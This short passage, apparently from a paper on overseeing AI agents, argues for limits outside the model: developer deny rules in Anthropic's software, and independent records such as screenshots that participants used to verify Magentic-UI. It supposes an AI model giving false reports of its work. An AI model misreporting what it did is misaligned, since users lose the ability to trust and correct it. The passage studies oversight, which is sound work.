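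The theoretical argument that an agent needs no commitment applies only if the agent shares the user's payoff, and nobody has shown that these agents do. Designers can therefore put some limits outside the model. In Anthropic's software, a developer can write rules that deny certain actions before any request reaches the user. Such rules can't correct a false report from the model, so the user also needs a record that the model didn't write, such as the screenshots that several participants used to check Magentic-UI's work.
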